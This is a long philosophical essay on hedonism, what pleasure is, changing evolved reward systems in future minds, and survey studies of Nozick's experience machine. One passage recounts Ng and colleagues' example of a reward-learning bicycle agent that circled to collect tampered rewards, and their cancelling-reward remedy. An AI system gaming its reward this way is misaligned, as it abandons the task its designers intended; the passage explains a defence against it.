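# Pleasure as the goal of future minds, and the risk of altering evolved reward systems

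## Pleasure, motivation and the ways of changing them

Some philosophers and futurists hold that pleasure is good whatever produces it, and that future minds should therefore have as much of it as possible. Suppose a woman feels intense joy on finishing a piece of work, and a brain implant could give her as much joy at the press of a switch. On this view, the two experiences are equally good. Opponents reply that joy from the switch is worth less, or that anyone who had such a switch would soon come to harm. They often make both objections together.

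### What hedonists claim

Hedonism about value is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. Money, for example, is a means rather than an end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* explains that a hedonist would value it because the food, shelter and marks of status it buys bring pleasure or prevent pain. Pleasure here includes all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) defines it, and not only bodily thrills. Displeasure is also broader than pain, since nausea and vertigo are unpleasant without hurting. Pain can also occur without displeasure, and *Can they Feel?* (Graham, 2018) discusses people who report a pain but do not mind it.

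Psychological hedonism is a different claim, that only pleasure and displeasure ever motivate people. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, asserted both doctrines in the opening sentences of his best-known book, which may be why readers still confuse them, but they are independent. Joseph Butler objected in 1729 that people desire esteem and knowledge, and David Hume added hunger, vengeance and the happiness of others. If Butler and Hume were right, psychological hedonism is false, but hedonism about value could still be true, because pleasure could be the only good even if nobody pursued it.

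Hedonism about welfare concerns what makes a life go better for the one living it, which need not be the same as what makes the world better. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century critic of hedonism, imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous have the pleasure and the vicious have the pain. In the second, it is the reverse. Ross judged the first world better. Anyone who agrees with him must give up hedonism about value but can keep hedonism about welfare, because the pleasures of the vicious can still be good for them, and that is what seems wrong with the second world.

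Classical utilitarianism adds to hedonism about value the rule that the right act is the one that produces the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. Hedonism alone contains no such rule, and an egoist can accept it while pursuing only his own enjoyment. Moving from "pleasure is the only good" to "build minds with as much of it as possible" therefore requires further premises, for instance that people ought to increase total pleasure and that pleasure in a newly made mind adds to it. Hedonists can accept the premise about new minds, and the entry *Hedonism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for versions of the doctrine that count the pleasure of any being able to have it, "natural" or artificial.

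### What pleasure is

Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes an experience a pleasure. On the felt-quality account, it is how the experience feels. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, argues that every pleasant experience contains one distinctive kind of feeling. Critics since Henry Sidgwick have objected that they can find no such feeling common to a swim, a novel and a good dinner. On the desire account, which Heathwood (2007) defends in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it wants it, at that moment, for its own sake. This explains what the swim and the dinner share, but it seems to reverse the order of explanation, since people ordinarily suppose that they want an experience to continue because it is pleasant. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* proposes a compromise, on which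 pleasures are experiences that dispose us to desire them because of how they feel.

The choice between these accounts rarely matters for humans, because people mostly want the experiences that feel good, but it could matter for minds unlike ours. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* argues against the felt-quality account with the case of a creature whose experience of chocolate feels exactly like yours but who is utterly indifferent to it. If engineers built a billion such creatures and fed them chocolate, a felt-quality theorist would have to say that the engineers had created a great deal of pleasure, while Heathwood would have to say that they had created none.

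Accounts of pleasure based on attitudes also face difficult cases. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, objects that they risk excluding infants and mice if having the attitude means thinking something like "I am glad that this is happening". They may also be too broad. Fred Feldman, who identifies pleasure with the attitude of being pleased about something, has written that such pleasures "need not have any feel", and on that view it is hard to see why a mind that felt nothing would not qualify. Asking a mind whether it feels pleasure would not settle the matter, because a program might talk movingly about sunsets without enjoying them, as Berridge (2018) pointed out in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*.

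### Liking, wanting and learning

Psychologists who study reward divide it into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure of experiencing something. Wanting, also called incentive salience, is the motivational pull of something, and it can be strong without any pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* defines learning as the associations and predictions about future rewards that a creature forms from past ones. For example, wanting draws a walker into a bakery when she smells it, liking is her enjoyment of the first bite, and learning leads her to expect the same enjoyment when she turns into the street the next day.

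Wanting in the sense of incentive salience is narrower than the everyday word. Berridge distinguishes it from cognitive desire, which a person has after thinking about a goal and deciding on it. Incentive salience usually makes such desires more urgent, but it can also work against them, as when someone who has resolved to walk past a bakery feels drawn to go in. It also differs from the desire in Heathwood's account of pleasure, which concerns an experience already under way. So even on that account, a strong pull towards something does not prove that having it will be pleasant.

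When Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks, he means a brain reaction that may occur without awareness, whereas hedonists about value normally count only pleasure that someone consciously feels. Experiments on rats, and later on people, have separated liking from wanting, but not every theorist divides reward so sharply. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that genes specify certain things as goals, which explains both the effort to get them and the feeling on getting them. This would be an efficient way for evolution to produce both, but it would also mean that an engineer who changed one should expect to disturb the other.

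### Reward allocation and the baseline of mood

Reward allocation is the pattern of which events produce pleasure or motivation in a creature, and how much each produces. Humans get pleasure from sugar, gaining other people's esteem, company and rest, and little or none from filing tax returns. It is logically possible for a creature to enjoy filing tax returns and be indifferent to sugar.

A mouthful of sugar tastes sweet at once, but the body takes much longer to detect whether it was nourishing. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that liking is a quick first guess at how much good the food will do, and that slower information from digestion can later overrule it.

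An allocation sets how much someone likes a thing separately from how much they want it, and the two can differ. A man might work for ten years in the hope of a promotion that pleases him for only a week. He might also enjoy every dinner with old friends and still find it an effort to arrange one. Liking and wanting also change with circumstances. For example, lying in bed is much more pleasant after a long walk than after a long sleep.

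Besides these particular pleasures, each person has a hedonic baseline (also called a hedonic set point), the level of mood to which they tend to return. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of pleasure or distress as a new situation becomes normal, and natural selection may have favoured it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, baseline mood and small departures from it matter most, cumulatively, to how a life feels, though discussions of pleasure focus on sweets and caresses. A proposal to fill the future with pleasure therefore need not involve ecstasy.

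### Raising, flattening and reassigning

There are three ways to alter the pleasures a creature already has. Raising the baseline makes all states more pleasant but keeps the differences between better and worse ones. Flattening makes all states equally pleasant. Reassigning attaches pleasure or motivation to different events than evolution did.

Suppose an hour of work gives a woman 6 units of pleasure, an hour of eating 4, and an hour of idleness 1. This example relies on the large assumption that pleasure comes in units that can be added.

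| Hour spent on | Before | Baseline raised by 3 | Flattened at 7 | Work and idleness reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Food | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Idleness | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Total for one hour of each | 11 | 20 | 21 | 11 |

After the raise, work is still 2 units more pleasant than food, and food is still 3 units more pleasant than idleness. Flattening slightly increases the total, but her pleasures no longer give her any reason to get up. Reassigning leaves the total unchanged. Even if she spends all three hours on whatever she enjoys most, she now gets 18 units from idleness, the same as she used to get from work. The difference appears later, when she runs out of food because she has stopped earning it.

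The table simplifies in a way that favours raising the baseline. Adding 3 to every value preserves the differences between them but not the ratios. Work was six times as pleasant as idleness and is now little more than twice as pleasant. She will work as before if her effort depends on the difference, but may slacken if it depends on the ratio. Which of these is true of people is an empirical question that can't be settled by the definition of raising the baseline.

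The table also lists only liking. If her liking became a constant 7 but her wanting did not change, she might keep working as hard as ever. If only her wanting changed, so that she wanted to be idle, she would lie about all day and enjoy it very little.

### Two objections that often arrive together

The objection from source is that a pleasure's value depends partly on where it comes from. Some proponents think that pleasure in cruelty or in an illusion has no value or is bad. Feldman developed versions of hedonism in which a pleasure counts for less if its object is unreal or doesn't deserve to be enjoyed. Bentham disagreed with the objection, holding that equal amounts of pleasure are equally valuable whether they come from poetry or from push-pin, a parlour game of his day.

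This objection is easy to confuse with another view. A pluralist, who thinks there are several basic goods, may say that the joy of the switch is as good as the joy of finishing the work, but that finishing the work is also good. She rejects hedonism but still thinks pleasure is good whatever produces it. She would choose the work, and so would someone who thinks the joy of the switch is worth less, so you cannot tell from their choices alone which view they hold.

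The objection from danger concerns the consequences of altering pleasure and motivation. Both steer behaviour and learning, so altering them may produce a creature that neglects its health, misjudges its situation or stops learning from its mistakes. A hedonist can accept this objection, because a ruined life usually contains less pleasure.

Designers of programs that learn from reward have faced a version of this problem. Dayan recounts how Ng and colleagues warned that tampering with rewards can pull a learner away from its intended task. One of their examples was a bicycle that went round in tiny circles. Their remedy was to give each situation a number and make any extra reward equal to the change in that number as the learner moves. If home counts as 0 and a place halfway to the goal as 5, going there earns 5 and coming back loses 5. The extra rewards cancel around any closed loop, so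 circling earns nothing, and once learning is complete they have no effect on the learner's estimates of what is worth having. This proves that some changes to reward are safe in that respect, but the proof doesn't cover changes that lack the cancelling property, and nobody has shown that an alteration to human pleasures would have it.

We can test which objection is at work by removing the other. Suppose the switch had no side effects, and its owner went on working, eating and keeping up with her friends as before. The objection from danger would no longer apply, but the objection from source would be as strong or as weak as before. Now suppose that a treatment increased her joy in honest work so much that she forgot to eat. The objection from source would not apply, but the objection from danger would, because she would starve.

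A raised baseline is harder to judge than the switch for someone who thinks the source of pleasure matters. In the table, the woman's pleasure during an hour of work rises from 6 units to 9. She feels all 9 while working, and about the work, but she has 3 of them because of the treatment and would have had the same 3 lying in bed. The objector has to decide whether those 3 units are pleasure in her work or pleasure from the treatment. Someone worried only about danger can skip that question and ask whether she is still motivated to get up in the morning.

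## The argument that pleasure is good whatever its source

If Bentham was right that pleasures differ only in quantity, the source of a pleasure matters only because it may lead to further pleasures and pains. But he gave little reason to think pleasure is good. In the passage Sizer quotes, he wrote that it is for pain and pleasure alone "to point out what we ought to do", which states the hedonist's conclusion without arguing for it.

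The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued for hedonism by asking readers to reflect on what is ultimately desirable. He expected them to agree that only conscious experiences have value in themselves, positive for pleasures and negative for pains. He defined pleasure as a feeling that an intelligent being who has it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, point out that this definition doesn't restrict pleasure to intelligent beings, just as a mushroom can be poisonous even if nobody ever eats it. Sidgwick thought that even a Stoic-leaning moralist ought to admit that pleasure, as a feeling, is desirable. The Stoic might still insist that sound philosophy shows such judgements to be illusions, and modern hedonists have tried to rule that out.

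### Knowing pleasure from the inside

Neil Sinhababu and Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argue that we know pleasure is good by being acquainted with it. Their arguments differ in detail, but both contain roughly these steps:

1. By attending to a pleasant experience, a person can tell what it is like, and part of what it is like is that it is good.
2. People are generally reliable about what their experiences are like.
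3. This goodness belongs to the experience itself, as brightness belongs to the experience of seeing a lemon.
4. Experiences that feel exactly alike share everything that belongs to the experiences themselves.
5. So if a pleasure is good, any pleasure that feels exactly like it is equally good, whoever has it and whatever caused it.

If the argument is sound, joy produced by flipping a switch is as good as the joy of finishing a piece of work, provided the two feel the same.

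Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, calls this way of forming beliefs phenomenal introspection. It can be accurate when perception is not. For example, someone who dreams of a fire is wrong that there is a fire but can be right about what the dream is like. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a well-known sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. Sinhababu admits that he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good. When he does, he eats or drinks something pleasant, considers the experience, and is convinced again.

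Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. The telescope had proved accurate about distant things on earth, so Galileo had reason to trust it about Jupiter's moons. Similarly, introspection is accurate about how loud a sound seems, so we have reason to trust it about how good a pleasure is. This comparison depends on introspection doing the same job in both cases. Noticing that a sound is loud is plainly just noticing what it is like, but judging that a pleasure is good could involve a further judgment beyond that.

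Rawlette (2023), in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, holds that being intrinsically good just means having this felt quality, so there is no further verdict to reach. She imagines a scientist making an inventory of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Someone who had never felt either might still desire some things and avoid others, but would not know what it means for anything to justify a desire.

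G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind on the grounds that "Is pleasure good?" seems an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that the question seems open only because "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. If someone earnestly said that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would wonder whether they meant what we mean by "pleasant". That's probably true, but it doesn't show that pleasure is good by definition. We would be just as puzzled by someone who earnestly denied that other people have minds, even though it isn't true by definition that they do.

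Joe Carlsmith, who thinks the whole argument is bad, objects that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the feeling and not part of the natural world, direct acquaintance with the feeling doesn't explain how anyone could know about the value. Sinhababu and Rawlette avoid this problem by making goodness a natural feature of experience, but they then have to explain why that feature matters morally. Sinhababu's explanation is that good things are those that hope and delight represent accurately, and that these pleasant feelings are accurate when what they represent is also pleasant. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* only sketches this theory of representation, though his explanation depends on it.

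The argument has a further gap, because pleasure might be good as an end but only when it has the right history. A widow may treasure her wedding ring for its own sake, and not for anything she can do with it, yet care nothing for a perfect replica, because the ring's history is part of why it matters to her. Introspection can't rule out that pleasure is good in the same way. Sinhababu himself says that introspection alone produces no beliefs about relations between our experiences and things outside them, so a person can't tell by attending to her joy that its cause makes no difference to its value.

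### Evolution and the sense that sources matter

Objectors who say that the cause of a pleasure affects its value also need evidence, and they usually appeal to the intuition that it does. Hedonists reply that we would have this intuition even if it were false.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek base their case for impartial ethics on a reply of this form. They use an evolutionary debunking argument, meaning that they trace a belief to natural selection and claim that selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. Such an argument can show that our finding a belief convincing is poor evidence for it, but not that the belief is false. They apply it to partiality. Selection would favour creatures who cared most about their own survival, their relatives and the partners they cooperated with, so we should expect people to be convinced that their own family matters more, whether or not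 it does. Impartial concern for strangers normally reduces fitness, so they think it more likely that we grasp that principle by reason. They call this argument persuasive but not decisive.

The evolutionary argument extends easily to the sources of pleasure. Ancestors who cared whether they had really fed their children would have left more descendants than those who were content with the feeling of having done so. We should therefore expect people to prefer the real thing to an identical feeling, even if the real thing were valuable only for its effects. Roger Crisp makes a similar argument about accomplishment in a 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*. Hunter-gatherers probably gave food, esteem and status to those who achieved more, and children learn their values from what others admire. He grants that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but says that its value seems to depend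 less on other people's views and that all human beings have sought it.

Crisp also imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and lives virtuously and autonomously, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. A pluralist could share this doubt and still reject hedonism, by holding that accomplishment adds to a life only when the person enjoys it. Crisp discusses a similar view about appreciating beauty, and asks why appreciation can't contribute to welfare on its own if it can contribute alongside enjoyment. But many things work only in combination, as a lock and its key do. Crisp claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view.

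Sinhababu reaches a stronger conclusion from moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with the suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. People have disagreed as deeply about slavery and genocide. When two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so this much disagreement means a great deal of error. He concludes that the processes that produce most moral beliefs must be unreliable. He thinks this doesn't count against introspection, because it produces very few moral beliefs. When people call a pleasure bad, as some do with sexual pleasure, he attributes the judgment to disgust or guilt.

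#### Whether the argument also debunks pleasure

Guy Kahane replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that evolutionary debunking arguments also threaten hedonism. If selection explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks us to think how few descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that such explanations are plausible. Kahane argues that they then face a dilemma. If debunking works, they lose the belief that suffering is bad, and the principle that everyone's good counts equally gives no guidance because there is no good left to count. If they can keep the belief about suffering, their argument against partiality fails.

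In the 2012 paper that Kahane is criticising, Singer and de Lazari-Radek remarked that if every theory of welfare is open to debunking, none has the advantage of being the only one to escape it. Kahane takes them to mean that the debate about welfare can carry on as before, and he compares the debaters to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If the members discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than resume their disagreement.

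Sinhababu's better answer is that the belief in pleasure's goodness is a by-product of reliable introspection. Selection favoured reliable introspection because creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed useless beliefs about their surroundings, and the same ability lets us recognise that pleasure is good. Katz (2008) also finds it hard to see how anyone could discredit the apparent goodness of one's own pleasure by tracing it to an emotional reaction, as critics have done with other moral judgements.

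Hedonists can also say that Street's example is about which things cause pleasure and pain. Natural selection explains why broken bones hurt and sugar tastes good, rather than the reverse. A creature that enjoyed having broken bones would soon have died, but its enjoyment could still have been as good as any other pleasure.

Street would not accept this division. She holds that pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop, and that its badness depends on this attitude. If so, selection shaped the attitude and the badness together. Rawlette replies that the badness is itself felt. Patients on morphine can still feel an injury without feeling the badness, and newborn babies seem to suffer though they can't form plans to avoid anything. She also cites Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost feeling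 in their hands and feet. The warnings didn't stop the patients from injuring themselves. When Brand's team made the warnings painful, by delivering them to a part of the body that still had feeling, patients preferred to switch the system off.

These cases support the claim that pain has a felt quality that powerfully motivates people, but they don't show that this quality is objectively bad. A creature that mistook loud noises for quiet ones would be in danger, but being wrong about the objective value of pain wouldn't endanger a creature that still avoided pain as reliably as we do. So natural selection gives us reason to trust the belief "this hurts", but it supports the belief "this is bad" to the same degree only if, as Rawlette claims, both beliefs are about the same fact.

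### Rival views and a cruel pleasure

Suppose a man enjoys watching a stranger in pain. He gets 10 units of pleasure, and the stranger suffers 50 units of displeasure. In another version, the stranger is an actor who feels no pain, but the man is fooled and gets the same 10 units.

A hedonist who ignores sources must say the man's pleasure is good in both versions. With a real victim, the scene is still bad overall, by 40 units. Rawlette accepts that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically as good as an equal pleasure in nursing an injured bird, but adds that a taste for others' suffering is among the worst traits anyone can have, because of what it leads to. This view is harder to accept in the version with the actor. If the man dies that night, his cruelty will do no further harm, and the hedonist must say that his enjoyment made the world 10 units better.

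John Stuart Mill wanted to stay a hedonist but thought that some pleasures were superior in quality as well as quantity. Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster shows the appeal of this view. A soul awaiting birth can choose either the composer's 77 years or the life of an oyster, which has only mild sensual pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If only quantity counts, a long enough oyster life must be better. Mill held that one pleasure is higher than another if people well acquainted with both would not give it up for any quantity of the other. His critics object that either the higher pleasure is simply more pleasant, which makes the difference one of quantity, or it is better for some other reason, such as nobility, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

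Crisp tries to defend Mill by pointing out that people always refer to qualities when they explain what they enjoy. A reader of *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no amount of cold lemonade could match her enjoyment of its wit and syntax, but her enjoyment is still what makes the novel good for her. Mill's test would judge the cruel man's pleasure by the preferences of people who have known both cruelty and, say, friendship. If they would not exchange friendship for any amount of cruelty, his pleasure is a low one, though still worth something. The result is the same whether his victim is real or an actor, because his experience is the same.

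In Fred Feldman's adjusted versions of hedonism, a pleasure's value also depends on whether its object is real and deserves to be enjoyed. Truth-adjusted hedonism gives a pleasure more value if what the person is pleased about is true. This explains why it seems worse to be happy about a spouse's fidelity when the spouse is secretly unfaithful than to be equally happy when the spouse is faithful. On its own, however, it reduces the value of the cruel man's pleasure in the actor but leaves his pleasure in the real victim at full value, which is an unwelcome result. Desert-adjusted hedonism reduces the value of both pleasures, because a stranger's suffering does not deserve to be enjoyed.

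Both adjustments raise a question like the one Crisp asked about appreciating beauty. If truth can make a pleasure better, for example, why isn't truth good by itself? A defender of Feldman can reply that every good is still a pleasure, and that truth adds no value unless someone enjoys it. But anyone who accepts either adjustment must give up the claim that pleasures that feel alike are equally good.

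According to desire theories, something is good for a person because it satisfies a desire she has, or would have if she were well informed. One attraction of these theories is that they respect what Singer and de Lazari-Radek, following Peter Railton, call the resonance requirement. It is odd to tell someone who has no desire for the feeling hedonists call pleasure that this feeling is what is good for him. Desire theories also explain why a person might reasonably refuse a pleasant illusion, since she may want the real thing. For the same reason, they imply that if the cruel man wants a real person to suffer, a real victim is better for him than an actor. A theorist who dislikes this implication can count only the desires the man would have if he were better informed, but a well-informed sadist may still want a real victim.

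Objective list theories say that several things are good for people, whether or not they want them. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy, because a life full of pleasure and satisfied desires could still be a poor one without the other items. If a list includes all pleasure, the cruel man gains something in both versions, though not friendship or achievement. If it includes only pleasures that are not malicious, he gains nothing. Only the second kind of list makes the value of pleasure itself depend on its source.

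### From a good to the only goal

Even if the argument from acquaintance succeeds completely, it shows only that pleasure is good and that equal pleasures are equally good. To show that nothing else is good, Sinhababu needs the additional premise that we have no reliable way of discovering other goods, which he defends with the arguments from disagreement and evolution. He concludes, with suitable modesty, that pleasure is probably the only good thing, and that we should doubt rather than deny that other things are good.

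This modesty matters to anyone planning a future. Suppose a designer thinks there is a one in ten chance that friendship has a value of its own, worth 50 units of pleasure. If she multiplies that value by its probability, she should give up as many as 5 units of pleasure to keep friendship in her plans, even though she thinks hedonism is very likely true.

She also needs a premise connecting other people's pleasure with what she ought to do. Rawlette argues that when we are in pain, it seems to us that anyone who could help ought to, not just that we have a reason to help ourselves. She adds that a person over time is just a set of connected experiences, beliefs and desires, so no one has a special reason to care about their own future pain. But Sidgwick thought it rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to pursue everyone's, and he despaired of deciding between them. Even if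 everyone's pleasure counts, some duties might forbid producing more of it. Sinhababu accepts that this position is coherent but thinks there is no evidence for such duties.

Altering an existing mind raises a separate difficulty. In another version of Crisp's story, the angel offers to change the soul's desires so that it would want an oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp then explained pleasure in terms of desire, and he concluded that a hedonist must "bite the bullet" and call the oyster life better for the altered soul. He denied that this makes it better for us as we are. By the time Crisp (2006) published the finished article, he had come to think that enjoyment has a distinctive feel, but the angel could offer to increase that feeling instead of changing the soul's desires.

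Finally, a designer who accepts all these premises might still not build minds that aim at pleasure. Hedonists have long recognised that people who pursue only their own pleasure often get less of it, and Crisp suggests that valuing accomplishment or understanding for its own sake may be a better route to happiness. A designer who wants the minds to have pleasure might therefore give them other goals, such as finishing a novel or understanding the stars.

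## The experience machine and what people say about it

A designer who gives minds goals other than pleasure, but only because those goals will make them enjoy life more, still treats pleasure as the only thing worth having. Many philosophers think a single thought experiment refutes this view. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A woman using it would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was really writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. Others could connect too, so nobody would need her to stay outside.

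Nozick expected readers to refuse the machine. People want to do certain things, he wrote, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. The machine would also confine them to a world that human beings had made up. To correct these faults, he imagined a transformation machine, which could make someone brave before they connected, and a result machine, which could produce in the real world whatever effects they would have had. He thought something would still be missing, because people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

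In 1989 Nozick restated the case so that people would connect to the machine for life and forget having done so. He had no objection to short visits. Since almost anyone would prefer the machine to a life of torture, he also narrowed the question to whether life in it would be the best possible life, or tie for best, as it should if only experience matters.

Nozick also described a case without a machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Nozick thought that few of us would want such a life for our own children, however happy it was. Since the case involves no tank or electrodes, a reader who agrees can't be reacting to them.

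### From refusing the machine to what is good

Nozick's case supports an argument against hedonism about welfare with roughly these steps:

1. Life in the machine would be at least as pleasant as life outside it.
2. Most people would refuse to connect for life.
3. So most people care about something besides how their lives feel.
4. The best explanation is that something besides experience is good for people.

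The same argument would refute any theory on which a person's welfare depends only on her experiences.

Refusing to enter the machine is weaker evidence than it seems that people care about something besides experience. A father might refuse because his children need him, which would show what he thinks he owes them, not what he thinks is good for him. Matthew Silverstein has suggested that people refuse out of a concern for pleasure. For example, the thought of climbing into the tank is distressing, and people often avoid brief distress even when a long benefit would follow, as when they put off going to the dentist. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who reviews the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, thinks this may explain some refusals. But to explain all of them, Silverstein needs psychological hedonism, and people who turn down a lifetime of bliss seem to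 be counterexamples to it.

The fact that people care about something also doesn't show that it is good for them. Most people value wealth, but someone who is indifferent to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Buscicchi therefore thinks the argument works only as an inference to the best explanation. If ten people in a building say they smell gas, the best explanation is usually that there is gas, but not if they have all just read a notice warning them about a leak. Similarly, a widespread preference for reality is evidence that reality is good for people only if nothing else explains the preference better. Hedonists offer a rival explanation, which is that natural selection favoured the preference.

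A desire theorist can move more easily from what people prefer to what is good for them, because on her view contact with reality is good for anyone who wants it. But then the machine would be best for the minority who would rather connect to it. Nozick rejected this approach, writing that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it". He thought we desire this connection because we recognise its value. If so, our preferences are evidence about value only to the extent that we are good at recognising it, which depends partly on why people refuse the machine.

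### Would people leave the machine?

Dan Weijers counted 28 philosophers who had stated or implied that the thought experiment refutes hedonism or every theory of its kind. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. Sixty-six chose reality, and 13 (16%) chose to connect. Nozick was right about what most people would say, at least among these students. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Another 9% gave a hedonist's reason, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

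Hindriks and Douven (2018) found in *Nozick's experience machine* that 71% of people refused a shorter version of the offer. That is still a clear majority, but the share who accepted was almost twice that in Weijers's test.

Status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are, could explain many of these refusals. The bias is well documented in other settings. In two experiments with more than 300 Americans each, Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four classic tests of it and found strong support in three, including tests about choosing investments and jobs. Someone offered Nozick's machine would have to give up the only life she knows, so the bias would make her refuse even if she cared only about pleasure.

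In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed testing why people refuse Nozick's offer by asking whether they would leave a machine they were already in. People who refuse because they value reality should want to leave, while those who refuse because they prefer what they are used to should want to stay. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put the question to students. In his vignette, the participants are told that they have spent their lives in an experience machine that was meant for someone else. They can go back to their real lives, or they can stay and have the staff erase their memory of the conversation.

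De Brigard asked groups of 24 students whether they would stay in the machine, and gave each group a different description of their real life outside it. Of those told they would be in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, compared with 50% of those told they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another version, students were told only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% stayed.

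Buscicchi compares the 13% who chose reality in the prison version with the 84% who chose it in Weijers's test of the original story, and attributes the difference to reversing the status quo. But people in the prison version also had an obvious reason to stay in the machine, which was to avoid prison. The Monaco version is better evidence of attachment to the status quo. Reality there offers more pleasure as well as contact with the real world, so neither a hedonist nor Nozick would expect anyone to turn it down, yet half the students did. With only 24 students, though, that result is compatible with anything from about 30% to about 70% in a larger group.

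De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also suggests that risk aversion could explain why people refuse the machine, and points out that users of virtual environments such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. But people in Second Life know they are in a simulation, and the other people they meet there are real. Someone could value Second Life highly and still refuse Nozick's machine, whose user is deceived about everything.

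### A choice on behalf of a stranger

De Brigard's cases made the machine the status quo, so if people are biased towards whatever they are used to, his students were biased towards the machine. Weijers tried to give neither option this advantage. In his story, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and asked what was best for Boris.

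A slight majority, 54.5%, chose the machine for Boris. Later accounts give the sample as 82, but one of Weijers's notes gives 77. Only 77 is consistent with the percentage, since 42 out of 77 is 54.5% and no whole number out of 82 is. Weijers concluded that the story provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. That seems a little generous to hedonism, because 45% of participants thought Boris would be better off without the machine even though it offered him a vastly more enjoyable life.

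Status quo bias also doesn't explain the whole shift from 16% to 54.5%. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 of roughly 40 percentage points to rewriting Nozick's story to reduce irrelevant worries, 12 to making the choice for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may itself reduce status quo bias, but even then the bias would account for only 24 of the 40 points. The evidence for the last 12 is weak. In an earlier round of the experiment, 75 of 124 students favoured the machine when the stranger, Boris, had already spent half his life in one, against 45 of 93 when he had not. If his past made no difference, a gap that large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

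#### Friends and family

In 2011, Basil Smith offered a different explanation of De Brigard's results, which is that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. Wanting to keep one's friends isn't a bias, and may be sensible even for someone thinking only of her own good. Smith ran his own versions of the reversed case, in which people either had to start again outside or would find their surroundings and companions recreated. Weijers accepts these experiments as showing that losing relationships may have made status quo bias look much stronger than it was, though he thinks some bias remains.

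Weijers followed this up with US adults recruited online. He told 140 of them that they had tried a machine in which life was free of illness and vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, with enhanced versions of their favourite people. When he asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in it. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever they chose. Of these, 68% said they should accept.

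Weijers thinks the 42% weakens the use of the machine against hedonism, because even a fairly clean version of Nozick's offer attracted nearly half of those asked. The comparison between the groups helps hedonists less. Both machines supplied excellent copies of the participants' friends. People who stayed out to keep their friends therefore wanted the friends themselves and not only the experience of their company, unless they were thinking of what they owed their friends, which the instructions told them to ignore. If Smith is right, he has weakened the case for status quo bias and given some support to Nozick.

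#### Whether surveys can settle it

Smith objected more broadly that De Brigard's groups were too small, that De Brigard had said little about his procedure and that all the participants were students. The last complaint matters less than it might have, because when Smith put a similar reversed case to a more varied group from two countries, 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students. Weijers attributes most of the difference to Smith's greater emphasis on having to start life again.

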